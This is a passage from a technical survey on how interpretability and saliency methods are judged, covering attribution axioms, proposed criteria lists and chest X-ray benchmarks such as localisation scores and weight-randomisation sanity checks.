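The inner calculations differ only when x₁ is below 1, where both networks output 0, so the networks compute the same function. The output is 0 at the baseline (0, 0) and 1 at the input (3, 1), so completeness requires the two scores to add up to 1.

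Integrated Gradients follows the straight line through the points (3α, α), where both networks output ReLU(2α − 1). The output stays at 0 until α = ½. Over the second half of the line, the gradient is +1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, so the averages over the whole line are ½ and −½. Multiplying by the distances, 3 and 1, gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to 1, as required.

DeepLIFT, another attribution method, replaces the gradient at each unit with the change in the unit's output between baseline and input, divided by the change in the value entering it. It gives different scores for f and g, although they compute the same function. In f, the value entering the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1 and the ReLU's output rises from 0 to 1, a ratio of ½, so the scores are 3 × ½ = 1.5 and −1 × ½ = −0.5. In g, the inner unit ReLU(x₁ − 1) rises from 0 to 2 and the outer ReLU has a ratio of 1, so the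 scores are 2 and −1.

| Method | Scores for f | Scores for g | Total | Criterion it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1 | None of the three |
| Gradient times input | 3 and −1 | 3 and −1 | 2 | Completeness |
| DeepLIFT | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 | 1 | Implementation invariance |
| Guided backpropagation | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 | Sensitivity |

Guided backpropagation gives x₂ a score of zero because it discards negative gradients. But if x₁ stays at 3, raising x₂ from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 2 to 1. At the input (3, 1), the scores of 1 and 0 add up to the output only by coincidence, since at (4, 1) the scores are the same but the output is 2. A correct total for one image therefore does not prove that a method satisfies completeness.

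*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (2022) explains the linearity axiom using models that vote. If a hospital averages the outputs of two classifiers, each input's score for the combined model should be the average of its scores for the two classifiers. The dummy axiom requires a score of zero for any input that never affects the output. Symmetry requires equal scores for two inputs that have equal values and play the same role in the function.

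*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains that a strict enough set of axioms can leave only one method. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that among methods that add up gradients along a single path, only Integrated Gradients preserves symmetry. If a method may average over several paths, others qualify, including Shapley–Shubik. They reject Shapley–Shubik for images partly because of the computation it requires. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, so a single path takes 10,000 runs of the network, and there are 10,000 factorial possible paths.

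Implementation invariance suits pixel scores better than accounts of a network's internal workings. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations* argues that without it, scores might carry information about the network's architecture, but a researcher who wants to know how a particular network computes its output needs that information. A label such as "channel 12 detects ribs" cannot satisfy the axiom, because a network that computes the same function may have no such channel. The axioms also don't require scores to be useful to a reader, so a list of 50,176 pixel scores can satisfy all of them and still be useless to a doctor.

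### Predictive accuracy, descriptive accuracy and relevancy

*Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) proposes three criteria. Predictive accuracy is how well the model approximates the data, and descriptive accuracy is how well the explanation describes what the model has learned, so the first two criteria separate errors in the model from errors in the explanation. The third, relevancy, requires the explanation to give a particular audience insight into a chosen problem.

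A pneumonia classifier could fail each criterion separately. If it is often wrong, even a perfect explanation of it reveals little about pneumonia. If it is usually right because it relies on a hospital marker in the corner of the image, a map that highlights the lungs has low descriptive accuracy. A correct list of the final layer's 2,048 weights might be relevant to an engineer but not to a radiologist.

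Researchers can measure predictive accuracy on images they kept out of training. Murdoch and colleagues add that average accuracy is not enough, since the error may be much higher for one class. They define descriptive accuracy but give no formula for it. *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations* (2020) splits descriptive accuracy into trueness and precision, two terms from an international standard for measurement. Suppose a region adds 3 points to a score. A method that gives 1, 3 and 5 in three runs has good trueness, because its average is correct, but poor precision. If it gave 1 every time, it would be precise but wrong. Researchers can measure precision by repeating the calculation, but to measure trueness they need the right answer, which they seldom have unless they built or altered the network or the data themselves.

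Predictive and descriptive accuracy often conflict, because a simple model is easy to describe but may predict badly, especially on images. Murdoch and colleagues cite an exception, a stroke-risk model that achieved competitive accuracy with seven if-then statements based on data from 12,586 patients. However, its rules use recorded facts such as age and earlier illnesses, whereas an X-ray consists of pixels. *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (2021) applies the same three criteria to deep networks, including skin-cancer classifiers, and notes that predictive accuracy and relevancy need not conflict either.

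*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) extends the three criteria from the 2019 proposal, which Yu also worked on, into a five-tier framework called TRUST. The three criteria form the lowest tier. The next tiers require that experts can review the explanations efficiently, that explanations are stable and mean the same thing to different readers, and that the method works on dozens of datasets. In the highest tier, the method must lead to a prediction that a new experiment confirms.

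Iterative random forests, a method based on decision trees, did best of the four methods they graded. In a study of heart disease, biologists reviewed its proposed gene interactions mixed with decoys, without knowing which were which, and laboratory experiments later confirmed four of five. But Yu helped develop this method, and it inspired the framework, so its high grade is weak evidence that the tiers identify good methods. None of the four case studies examines an image classifier.

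### Claims that a test could refute

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that researchers too readily trust explanations that look convincing. For example, if a neuron responds most strongly to random static, a program that searches for its ideal input may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like static. Their main recommendation is to turn each interpretation into a claim that an experiment could refute. They show how to strengthen a claim about feature-selective neurons, which respond mainly to one feature.

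| Strength | Claim | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function | No result could contradict it |
| Weak | If selectivity matters, such neurons should exist | They might exist without affecting the output |
| Average | If selectivity is needed for accuracy, switching off such neurons should lower accuracy | It has no rival explanation to compare with |
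| Strong | Switching off curve-selective neurons should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to their selectivity; if combinations of neurons matter more, removing a curve direction spread over many neurons should lower it further | It needs a measure of selectivity and both experiments |

The same steps work for a channel's label in an X-ray classifier. The claim "this channel detects drainage tubes" can be tested by checking whether removing the channel lowers the collapsed-lung score more in images with tubes than in images without them, and more than removing a random channel does.

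Tests of this kind have overturned popular ideas, including the assumption behind many studies that neurons responding mainly to one class are important. Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on this selectivity and found that the networks needed little of it and were sometimes more accurate with less. They changed the training instead of switching off neurons afterwards because switching off a neuron shows only the effect on a network that has already learned to rely on it.

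They also recommend quantitative measurements instead of visual inspection, a baseline for every visual explanation, and experiments with people when the explanation is meant for people. For a saliency map, the baseline could be the output of a simple edge detector, which uses no information about the classifier. If the map looks like the edge detector's output, its plausible appearance is no evidence that it describes the classifier. But a claim can be falsifiable and true without being worth knowing, so falsifiability works best alongside a test of relevance.

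### Counts of weights and nodes

The simplest proxies for interpretability are counts, such as the number of non-zero coefficients in a linear model or the number of nodes in a decision tree. Murdoch and colleagues explain that when only a few coefficients are non-zero, a reader can interpret the sign and size of each one, provided that small changes in the data do not change which ones are non-zero.

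In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) used sparsity and tree size in a benchmark of sixteen methods on 216 tabular datasets. They did not rank different kinds of model by interpretability because they found no consistent way to compare, say, five coefficients with five nodes. Doshi-Velez and Kim raised the same problem in 2017.

Parameter count is a poor measure of interpretability for a network with millions of parameters. Removing 90 per cent of ResNet-50's weights would cut the count to a tenth, but a list of the remaining 2.35 million would not explain the pneumonia score any better than the full list.

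A count can also change when the function does not. The network with two hidden units in the previous section has seven non-zero parameters, and its first unit has an outgoing weight of 3. Replacing that unit with two copies, with outgoing weights of 1 and 2, gives the same output for every input but raises the count to eleven. A count can be large even when the function is simple. The layer that averages an X-ray's brightness can be described in one sentence, but it has 50,176 non-zero weights.

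A smaller model is not always better, even when people can read all of it. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that experts may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts they know to a smaller, more opaque one. They propose counting "cognitive chunks", the basic units of an explanation, which might be pixels, regions or medical signs. This measures the size of the explanation rather than the network, and a person might notice the difference between three chunks and thirty.

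### Scalability as a criterion

*Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (Hornischer and Leitgeb, 2025) collects ten criteria from earlier work. The examples of failure in the table are illustrations.

| Criterion | Requirement | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Understandable | Uses terms that people understand | A printout of 2,048 channel values |
| Local and distributed | Covers single neurons and groups | Labels for single neurons only |
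| Mechanism-compatible | Reflects inputs, activations, outputs and the interactions between neurons | Every neuron is simply "on" or "off" |
| Uniform | Applies to all architectures and data types | Works only with convolutional layers |
| Scalable | Works for small and large networks | Runs out of memory on a large one |
| Transparent | Needs no further interpretation or black-box training | A second unexplained network writes the explanation |
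| Grounded | Rests on a philosophical account of interpretation | An "importance" score with no stated meaning |
| Faithful | Predicts what happens when someone alters the network | Switching off the "tube" neuron changes nothing |
| Correct | Matches the structure of the data | Similar cases get very different interpretations |
| Useful | Helps with needs such as debugging or fairness | Nobody can find an error with it |

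Their own method treats a neuron as a reason for or against a statement, such as "the image shows a 3". It records the neuron's activation on a sample of images, gives each image a weight of e raised to that activation, and compares the odds of the statement before and after the weighting:

strength = ½ ln( odds after / odds before )

Suppose two of four images show a 3, and a neuron has activation 2 on those and 0 on the others. The odds of an image showing a 3 are 1 to 1 before the weighting and e² to 1 after it, so the strength is ½ × 2 = 1. One neuron can favour several statements, so the method allows for polysemantic units.

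Hornischer and Leitgeb tested faithfulness on LeNet, a small convolutional classifier of handwritten digits. For images of a given digit, they took the 20 neurons in one layer that counted most strongly against that digit and replaced each activation with the neuron's average minus three times its current value. For every digit except 1, the classifier then always chose a different digit. They also tried to make the classifier choose a particular digit, which is harder because nine of the ten possible answers count as failures. This worked about 60 per cent of the time for seven digits and less well for 3, 4 and 9.

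The method needs only forward passes, so the computation stays manageable for large networks, but the amount to read still grows. With 1,024 sample images, as in the LeNet test, the last 2,048 channels of ResNet-50 would give about 2.1 million activations. Reducing them to strengths for one diagnosis would still leave 2,048 numbers. Sanchez and Yu address this by treating experts' time as a limited resource, like computing power. They suggest grouping similar explanations and giving experts the riskiest cases first.

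### Clinical lists

*Explainable medical imaging AI needs human-centered design* (Chen, Gomez and colleagues, 2022) argues that transparency is a relationship between a system and its users, so examining the algorithm alone cannot establish it. The paper reviews 68 studies of transparent medical image analysis from 2012 to 2021. Only three had tested the explanations with end users, and none reported studying users' needs before building the model.

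The INTRPRT guideline has six steps. Developers should specify the clinical situation and the users, justify the type of explanation, show that the model follows that justification, decide how to present the explanation, report the model's accuracy, and test both the correctness of the explanation and its effect on users. The guideline grades the evidence for the second step from 0 to 3. Level 0 means the developers did no research on users, and level 1 means they did a single round, such as one survey. Level 2 is public evidence, such as an accepted clinical scoring system, and level 3 is repeated feedback from users during development. A team that adds heat maps because the software is convenient is at level 0, even if the maps perform well in a technical test.

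Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis*, propose eight characteristics in three groups. Faithfulness, completeness and consistency concern the explanation; plausibility, understandability and clinical utility concern the doctor; and computational efficiency and generalisability concern the hospital. The list builds partly on Jin and colleagues' clinical guidelines, whose five criteria are understandability, clinical relevance, truthfulness, informative plausibility and computational efficiency. Informative plausibility means that how reasonable an explanation looks to a doctor should help to show whether the model's output is right. A method fails this criterion if its explanations look equally reasonable for correct and incorrect diagnoses.

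Hou and colleagues also rated families of self-explaining models. Attention-based models, which weight parts of the image as they compute the output, did well on efficiency but poorly on faithfulness. Concept-based models, which first predict named medical signs, did best on the characteristics of the explanation itself, but adapting them to a new disease requires extensive labelling. The ratings depend on what published papers report, so a low rating can mean that nobody has tested the method properly.

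### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Applies to | Is there a test? | With more parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments with people (two of the three levels) | User's performance | Yes | The same experiment works, but each new model needs its own |
| Attribution axioms | Explanation method | Yes, a proof or counterexample | Proofs still hold, but readability is not covered |
| Predictive accuracy | Model | Yes, on unseen data | Works unchanged |
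| Descriptive accuracy | Explanation | Partly; trueness needs a known answer | Known answers become harder to obtain |
| Relevancy | Explanation and its audience | Only with a study of that audience | Harder to meet if the explanation grows |
| Falsifiable claims | One stated claim | Yes, designed for the claim | Each test works, but there are more claims to test |
| Counts of weights or nodes | Model | Yes | The count is easy to compute but stops being informative |
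| Ten criteria, 2025 | Mainly the explanation method | For some, such as faithfulness | Scalability is one of the criteria |
| INTRPRT guideline | Design process and user's performance | Checklist and user study | Largely unaffected |
| Jin and colleagues' five criteria and the eight characteristics | Explanation, user and computing cost | For most | Computing cost may rise |
| TRUST tiers | Explanation method and model | Partly; many grades are judgements | Experts' time becomes the limit |

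Most of these tests can run on a large network. The main exceptions are measures based on parameter counts and tests that need either a known answer for the whole model or a person to read everything. Lipton's simulatability has the same limit.

### Readable summaries and faithful ones

An explanation that a doctor can read in a minute must leave things out. Suppose a collapsed-lung score is 4.0 points above its baseline. The edge of the lung contributes 1.5 points, a drainage tube contributes 0.9, and 1,600 other regions contribute 0.001 each. A summary that names the lung edge and the tube is easy to read but accounts for only 60 per cent of the increase. The full list accounts for all of it but has 1,602 entries. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) describes a similar trade-off between an interpretable model and a less interpretable one that better represents the original model's behaviour.

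*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes two camps that respond to this problem. The intrinsic camp holds that only models designed to be explained can be explained. If a model computes its diagnosis from a few named signs, listing those signs and their weights describes the last step exactly, and no separate summary is needed. The post-hoc camp, which explains models after training, replies that designers usually constrain only part of the model. The network that detects the signs is still a black box, and "air outside the lung" may be the wrong name for what it detects.

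Proponents of intrinsic interpretability reply that a post-hoc explanation is not guaranteed to be faithful, and that constraining a model's design need not reduce its accuracy. Hou and colleagues provide some support for the second claim. They report that concept-based models have matched black-box models on some medical images, particularly where doctors can express the relevant signs as concepts. They expect concept-based models to compare less well when a disease is subtle or the labels are poor.

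Madsen and colleagues think neither camp has produced many successes. They suggest designing models so that faithfulness is easy to measure, or training them so that a chosen type of explanation becomes faithful. They worry most about false but convincing explanations, because these give people unwarranted confidence in the model.

Another response is to accept a lossy summary and test what it predicts. Sanchez and Yu describe a brain-imaging method that finds the phrases that most raise a model's predicted response for one brain region, then uses a language model to sum them up in a short label such as "body parts". The label may oversimplify the phrases or add something false, so Sanchez and Yu mark the method down for descriptive accuracy. A language model then writes a story designed to activate the region, and researchers scan people as they take it in to see whether the region responds.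 Sanchez and Yu give the method a high grade for this step, although its predictions succeeded less often than those of iterative random forests. A radiology team could likewise accept a two-item summary if it correctly predicted how the score changes when someone removes the tube from the image.

### Agreement with experts

Several of the lists include agreement with medical knowledge as a desirable property. Hou and colleagues include plausibility among their criteria and describe overlap with expert-drawn regions as an easy way to estimate it. The argument for this criterion is that doctors know what a disease looks like and will notice when an explanation makes no medical sense.

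Murdoch and colleagues retell a case that shows both the value of expert review and the danger of rewarding explanations for agreeing with experts. Researchers trained a model on data from 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict the risk of death. The model was simple enough to display the effect of each factor as a curve, and it had learned that asthma lowered the risk, although doctors know that asthma raises it. Fewer patients with asthma had died because the hospital had treated them aggressively. If the hospital had used the model to decide whom to admit, it would have given these patients lower priority. The researchers found the error because the explanation contradicted medical knowledge. A criterion that rewarded agreement with experts would have given a higher score to an explanation that left asthma out.

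Disagreement can also occur when nothing is wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients highlighted the leaf under a cabbage butterfly as well as the insect, and they argue that context may legitimately contribute to a prediction. Scores can also differ in sign even when their location agrees with a specialist's. On a photograph of a diabetic patient's retina, the method gave positive scores to the edges of the lesions and negative scores to their interiors. An overlap score that ignored sign would count both as agreement with the specialist.

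To guard against persuasive but false explanations, Sanchez and Yu, who support expert review, recommend mixing in decoys and hiding from reviewers which explanations are real, so that a reviewer who approves of everything is easy to spot. They add that a familiar format should not rule out findings that challenge existing ideas. Blinding and decoys can show that experts distinguish real explanations from random ones, but not that the model uses the features the experts approved.

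Hornischer and Leitgeb separate these questions by listing "faithful" and "correct" as different criteria. An explanation is faithful if it matches the network and correct if it matches the world. If a faithful explanation of the drainage-tube classifier disagrees with a radiologist, the disagreement is evidence against the classifier. Without a separate test of faithfulness, the same disagreement could come from an unfaithful map of a good classifier, and agreement could come from a map that would highlight the lungs whatever the classifier had learned.

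## Benchmark tests: four criteria applied to chest X-ray classifiers

Recomputing a heat map from a network with random parameters should show whether the map would highlight the lungs regardless of what the classifier had learned. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) combined this check with three others and applied all four to eight saliency methods on chest X-rays. They chose a measurement and a score to beat for each criterion, so every method either passes or fails it.

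### The classifiers and the pass marks

The study used two public collections, one of 10,675 images for collapsed lung (pneumothorax) and one of 14,863 for pneumonia. The pneumothorax images come with pixel-by-pixel outlines of the collapsed area, and the pneumonia images with rectangular boxes. Arun and colleagues kept about a tenth of each collection for testing, or 1,068 pneumothorax images (246 showing the disease) and 1,486 pneumonia images (601 showing the disease).

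The tests used two architectures, InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121, trained first on everyday photographs and then on chest X-rays. InceptionV3 gave a random diseased image a higher score than a random healthy one 89 per cent of the time for pneumothorax and 94 per cent for pneumonia. For DenseNet-121, the figures were 91 and 93 per cent. Both classifiers had clearly learned to distinguish diseased images from healthy ones, so there was learned behaviour for a map to explain.

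The eight methods are the input gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, XRAI and two combinations of these. Smoothed Integrated Gradients applies SmoothGrad's averaging to Integrated Gradients, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map.

| Criterion | Comparison | Pass mark | Stricter pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Map and expert's region | Beat the average of all expert regions | Beat a network trained to locate the disease |
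| Weight randomisation | Maps before and after randomising the parameters | Be less alike than maps of different images | None |
| Repeatability | Maps from two separately trained InceptionV3 networks | Similarity above 0.5 | Beat two separately trained localisation networks |
| Reproducibility | Maps from InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121 | Similarity above 0.5 | Beat two separately trained localisation networks |

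### Localisation and the average mask

Arun and colleagues measured localisation by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). At a given threshold, every pixel above it counts as a prediction of disease. Precision is the share of those pixels that lie inside the expert's region, and recall is the share of the region that they cover. If a map highlights 1,000 pixels and 350 of them fall inside a region of 700, its precision is 0.35 and its recall is 0.5. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. The curve plots precision against recall for every threshold, and a perfect map has an AUPRC of 1.

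An uninformative map's precision is about equal to the region's share of the image at every threshold, so its AUPRC would be about 0.014 on the pneumothorax (collapsed lung) images that Cedro and Chlebus used. The more familiar area under the ROC curve has a chance level of 0.5 and is inflated for maps of small regions, because the many background pixels that a map leaves dark raise the score. Smoothed Integrated Gradients scored 0.640 on pneumothorax by that measure but only 0.024 by AUPRC.

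A map should also beat a baseline based only on where the disease usually occurs. Arun and colleagues averaged all the regions experts had marked in the training and validation images and used the result as the map for every test patient. This average mask contains no information about the individual patient or the classifier. For a more demanding comparison, they trained a U-Net on the pneumothorax outlines and a RetinaNet on the pneumonia boxes. These networks learn the location of the disease directly, whereas the classifiers were trained only on a yes-or-no label for each whole image.

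| Map | AUPRC, pneumothorax | AUPRC, pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients (lowest) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| XRAI (highest) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| U-Net or RetinaNet | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI beat the average mask. On pneumothorax, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM were statistically indistinguishable from the average mask, and the other four methods were worse. The standard deviation of XRAI's scores across pneumothorax images was 0.240, larger than their mean, so a doctor could not count on a good map for any particular patient. The higher scores for pneumonia are partly due to the bounding boxes, which have simple shapes and include pixels around the disease.

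The researchers also computed maps from networks with random parameters. On pneumonia, SmoothGrad and smoothed Integrated Gradients located the disease better with random parameters than with trained ones. For Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, the difference was not significant. Training the classifier therefore did not measurably improve localisation for any of these four methods on that dataset.

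Arun and colleagues recommend a detection or segmentation network for hospitals that want to locate disease. This is sound advice, but a U-Net's outline does not show why a separate classifier raised its score.

### Radiologists as a benchmark

A score of 0.224 is hard to judge without knowing how well people agree on the same task. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, measured that agreement for ten conditions, including the presence of medical devices. Two radiologists outlined the conditions on 668 test images, and three others outlined them independently. The first two radiologists' outlines served as the reference for both the saliency maps and the other three radiologists' outlines. The collection of images and outlines is called CheXlocalize.

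The benchmark covered seven methods: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Integrated Gradients, Eigen-CAM, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion. One measure was intersection over union, the area that two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. The other was the hit rate, which is how often the most important point on the map lies inside the reference outline. The two measures can give different results. On one image of fluid around the lung, the intersection over union was only 0.078, but the map's peak was inside the reference outline.

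Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 did best overall but scored 27 per cent below the radiologists on overlap and 29 per cent below on hit rate, averaged over the ten conditions. The overlap gap was widest for lung lesions, at 76 per cent. Small or irregularly shaped abnormalities were generally the hardest to locate, which is consistent with the coarse grid Grad-CAM uses. A high classification score did not guarantee a good map. For medical devices, the classifier's area under the ROC curve was 0.969, but the map's peak fell on a device only 36 per cent of the time.

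Grad-CAM overlapped the reference outlines more than the radiologists did on two conditions, collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) and consolidation, but this does not necessarily mean that it located them better. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, found that the benchmark radiologists drew smaller outlines than the reference group, typically 68 per cent of the area. A large highlighted region can overlap a large reference outline more than a careful, smaller outline does. Radiologists also disagree about boundaries, and their highest average overlap for any condition was 0.720, for an enlarged heart.

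Qiu used a stricter control than the average mask, adapted from tests on everyday photographs. The program draws a box around the strongest part of a map, then moves a box of the same size elsewhere, including to the centre of the image. If the moved box locates the condition equally well, the map's choice of position added nothing. On the large ChestX-ray14 collection, a fixed box could locate an enlarged heart every time, so Qiu excluded that condition. Grad-CAM beat the best moved box on two to four of the remaining seven conditions, depending on the classifier and the measure of overlap.

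On CheXlocalize, Grad-CAM's average score by one measure was 0.598, slightly below the 0.606 of the moved boxes. Radiologists passed the same test on between four and seven conditions, out of seven or eight. The number varies because the result changes when the two groups of radiologists swap roles, but even four passes show that the test can be passed.

Localisation benchmarks only require a model to output a position, so they also work on models too large to inspect. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) uses CheXlocalize and its radiologist benchmark to test multimodal language models, which take images and text.

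#### Saliency maps were not built to segment

One objection to all these scores is that a saliency map is supposed to show what the classifier used, not to outline disease. A classifier may need only the edge of a collapsed lung to recognise it, and most of the region outlined by the expert would then be dark on a faithful map. Arun and colleagues note that a drainage tube may lie mostly outside that region. They accept that saliency methods were designed for another purpose, but they tested localisation because clinical researchers were already using the maps to show where disease was.

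The hit rate partly addresses the objection, since it does not require a map to cover the whole abnormality. But a map that correctly points to a tube the classifier relied on would still count as a miss. Neither overlap nor hit rate shows whether the classifier or the map is at fault, so Saporta and colleagues warn that a team could reject a good classifier because of a bad map.

Better overlap can even come with worse faithfulness. Qiu multiplied two maps, one from the classifier and one from a network trained without diagnoses, which marks patches that look unusual compared with 1,000 other X-rays. The product located disease better than Grad-CAM on ChestX-ray14, but of the three kinds of map Qiu compared, it agreed least with the effect of covering parts of the image. One would expect this if the second map describes the patient's anatomy instead of the classifier.

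### Weight randomisation

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed the weight-randomisation test, which replaces a network's weights with random numbers and checks whether its saliency map changes. For the model f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient map is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the map. Everything a network has learned is in its parameters, so a map that stays the same when they are randomised cannot show what the network learned and is no use for finding errors in it.

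The main version of the test, a cascade, randomises the layer nearest the output, computes a new map, then randomises the next layer down as well, and continues until no trained parameters remain. Another version randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others unchanged. Adebayo and colleagues ran both on classifiers of photographs, clothing and handwritten digits. The input gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when layers were randomised, but the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps hardly changed and resembled the output of an edge detector.

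In a companion test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. The network could not have learned the real relationship between images and labels. Integrated Gradients still produced maps that clearly showed the shape of the digit, and an analyst could have mistaken them for sensible explanations.

#### Measuring the change on chest X-rays

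Arun and colleagues ran the cascade on InceptionV3 and compared maps with the structural similarity index (SSIM). It compares two maps patch by patch. For patches A and B,

SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

where μ is the average value in a patch, σ² is the variance, σ_AB is the covariance between the patches, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. Identical patches score 1. If two patches have the same average, variances of 4 and a covariance of 2, the first factor is 1 and the second is about 4/8, so the score is about 0.5.

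The researchers set a separate pass mark for each method by averaging the similarity of 50 random pairs of its maps from the trained network. A method passed if, after the whole network was randomized, the similarity between its new and original maps fell below this average. The reasoning is that randomizing the network should change a map at least as much as switching to another patient.

| Method | Pneumothorax: SSIM (pass mark) | Pneumonia: SSIM (pass mark) |
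|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.250 (0.239), fail | 0.173 (0.200), pass |
| SmoothGrad | 0.565 (0.314), fail | 0.253 (0.315), pass |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.306 (0.239), fail | 0.230 (0.212), fail |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 0.567 (0.501), fail | 0.324 (0.600), pass |
| Grad-CAM | 0.430 (0.435), pass | 0.369 (0.542), pass |
| XRAI | 0.814 (0.631), fail | 0.723 (0.646), fail |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.355 (0.359), pass | 0.234 (0.299), pass |
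| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.409 (0.627), pass | 0.494 (0.564), pass |

XRAI, the best method at localisation, failed clearly on both datasets, probably because it builds its maps from image regions whose outlines do not depend on the network's computations. Some of the other results are much less certain. On pneumothorax, Grad-CAM passed by 0.005 (standard deviation 0.106) and the input gradient failed by 0.011 (standard deviation 0.046).

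Guided backpropagation failed in the 2018 experiments but passed here, though only narrowly on pneumothorax. On both datasets, its similarity stayed too high to pass until the cascade reached the lowest layer. Arun and colleagues cite a theoretical result that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, which would explain why it responds so little to the upper layers.

The results also depend on the choice of measure. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020), a shorter paper by the same group on the same pneumonia collection, used rank correlation and overlap with the boxes instead of SSIM. By these measures, the input gradient and smoothed Integrated Gradients changed too little under randomisation, although both pass in the table above. Grad-CAM did well and XRAI badly by either approach,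 so those two results are the most reliable.

#### Criticism of the test

Part of the disagreement comes from whether studies keep the sign of the scores. Integrated Gradients maps kept much of their original ranking of pixels after randomisation when Adebayo and colleagues ignored signs, but with signs kept, the correlation with the original ranking dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports the same rapid drop, and finds that every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified is sensitive to the parameters. However, Arun and colleagues also kept the signs, and Integrated Gradients still failed under SSIM.

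Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that SSIM favors noisy explanations. If two patches are unrelated, their covariance is zero, and the second factor of the formula becomes C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂), which is close to zero. A method that produced random noise would therefore appear extremely sensitive to the parameters. Input gradients in deep networks look much like noise, which may be why they do so well on the test. Guided backpropagation does badly on the test, but it predicted the effect of blurring parts of an image better than the gradient did.

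Arun and colleagues set a separate pass mark for each method, which offers some protection. A noisy method also gives dissimilar maps for different patients, so its pass mark is low (0.239 for the input gradient, against 0.631 for XRAI). Pure static would have about the same similarity in both comparisons, so it would pass or fail by chance. That is better than passing every time, but a good test should reject static reliably.

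Two stability scores, which measure how little an explanation changes when the image changes slightly, have a similar weakness. In tests reported in *Meta-Evaluating Stability Measures* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024), both scores were correct for a decision tree, whose exact explanation was known, but neither identified random explanations as unstable.

Binder and colleagues also object to the order in which the cascade randomises the layers. Suppose the lower layers do not respond to a plain patch of grass. The layers above them then cannot use the grass, whether or not their parameters are random, so a faithful map should leave that patch dark before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues kept the lower layers of a trained network, randomised the rest, and found that many features stayed irrelevant for this reason. Some networks also have skip connections, which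 copy values past a layer. Randomising one layer of such a network, ResNet-34, left its scores for 1,000 classes clearly correlated with the originals, so a map that barely changed would have been right.

This objection applies to the early steps of a cascade, but less to the scores in the table, which Arun and colleagues measured after randomising every layer.

The choice of images also affects the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on pictures that contain two objects, such as a digit and a shape, with a separate network trained to recognise each. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object its network was trained to recognise, and the maps looked different from those of a random network. In a picture with one object on a plain background, a correct map and a meaningless one may both highlight the object. Chest X-rays are closer to the one-object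 case, since almost all the structure in the image is in the body.

Binder and colleagues accept that a good map should depend on the parameters. They object to ranking methods by how much their maps change, and to treating the test as the only one that matters.

#### A ceiling and a floor

Valerio and Ticona (2026), in *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle*, dealt with several of these problems by adding two reference points, a ceiling and a floor. They trained only a final layer for each of six large pretrained networks on photographs of cattle, repeating this 25 times per network. The ceiling is the correlation between maps from two halves of those 25 final layers, which shows how similar maps are when nothing important has changed. The floor is the correlation between maps of two different animals with the same diagnosis. A score near the ceiling after randomisation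 means that the map is not responding to changes in the network.

The ceilings were between 0.950 and 0.983. Randomising the final layer reduced the correlation for the main maps, which used Grad-CAM or a similar method, to between 0.025 and 0.191. On the three transformers, however, maps from a method called LeGrad still had correlations of 0.938 to 0.958 with the originals after Valerio and Ticona randomised the last block.

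The researchers also checked whether the network itself had changed, which answers the point about ResNet-34. When they randomized the last block, the three transformers changed their diagnosis in 4 to 8 of 12 images, but the LeGrad maps hardly changed, so they did not use LeGrad for their published maps. The sample is small, and the ceiling is probably too high for a test of whole networks because the 25 versions shared everything except the final layer.

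### Repeatability and reproducibility

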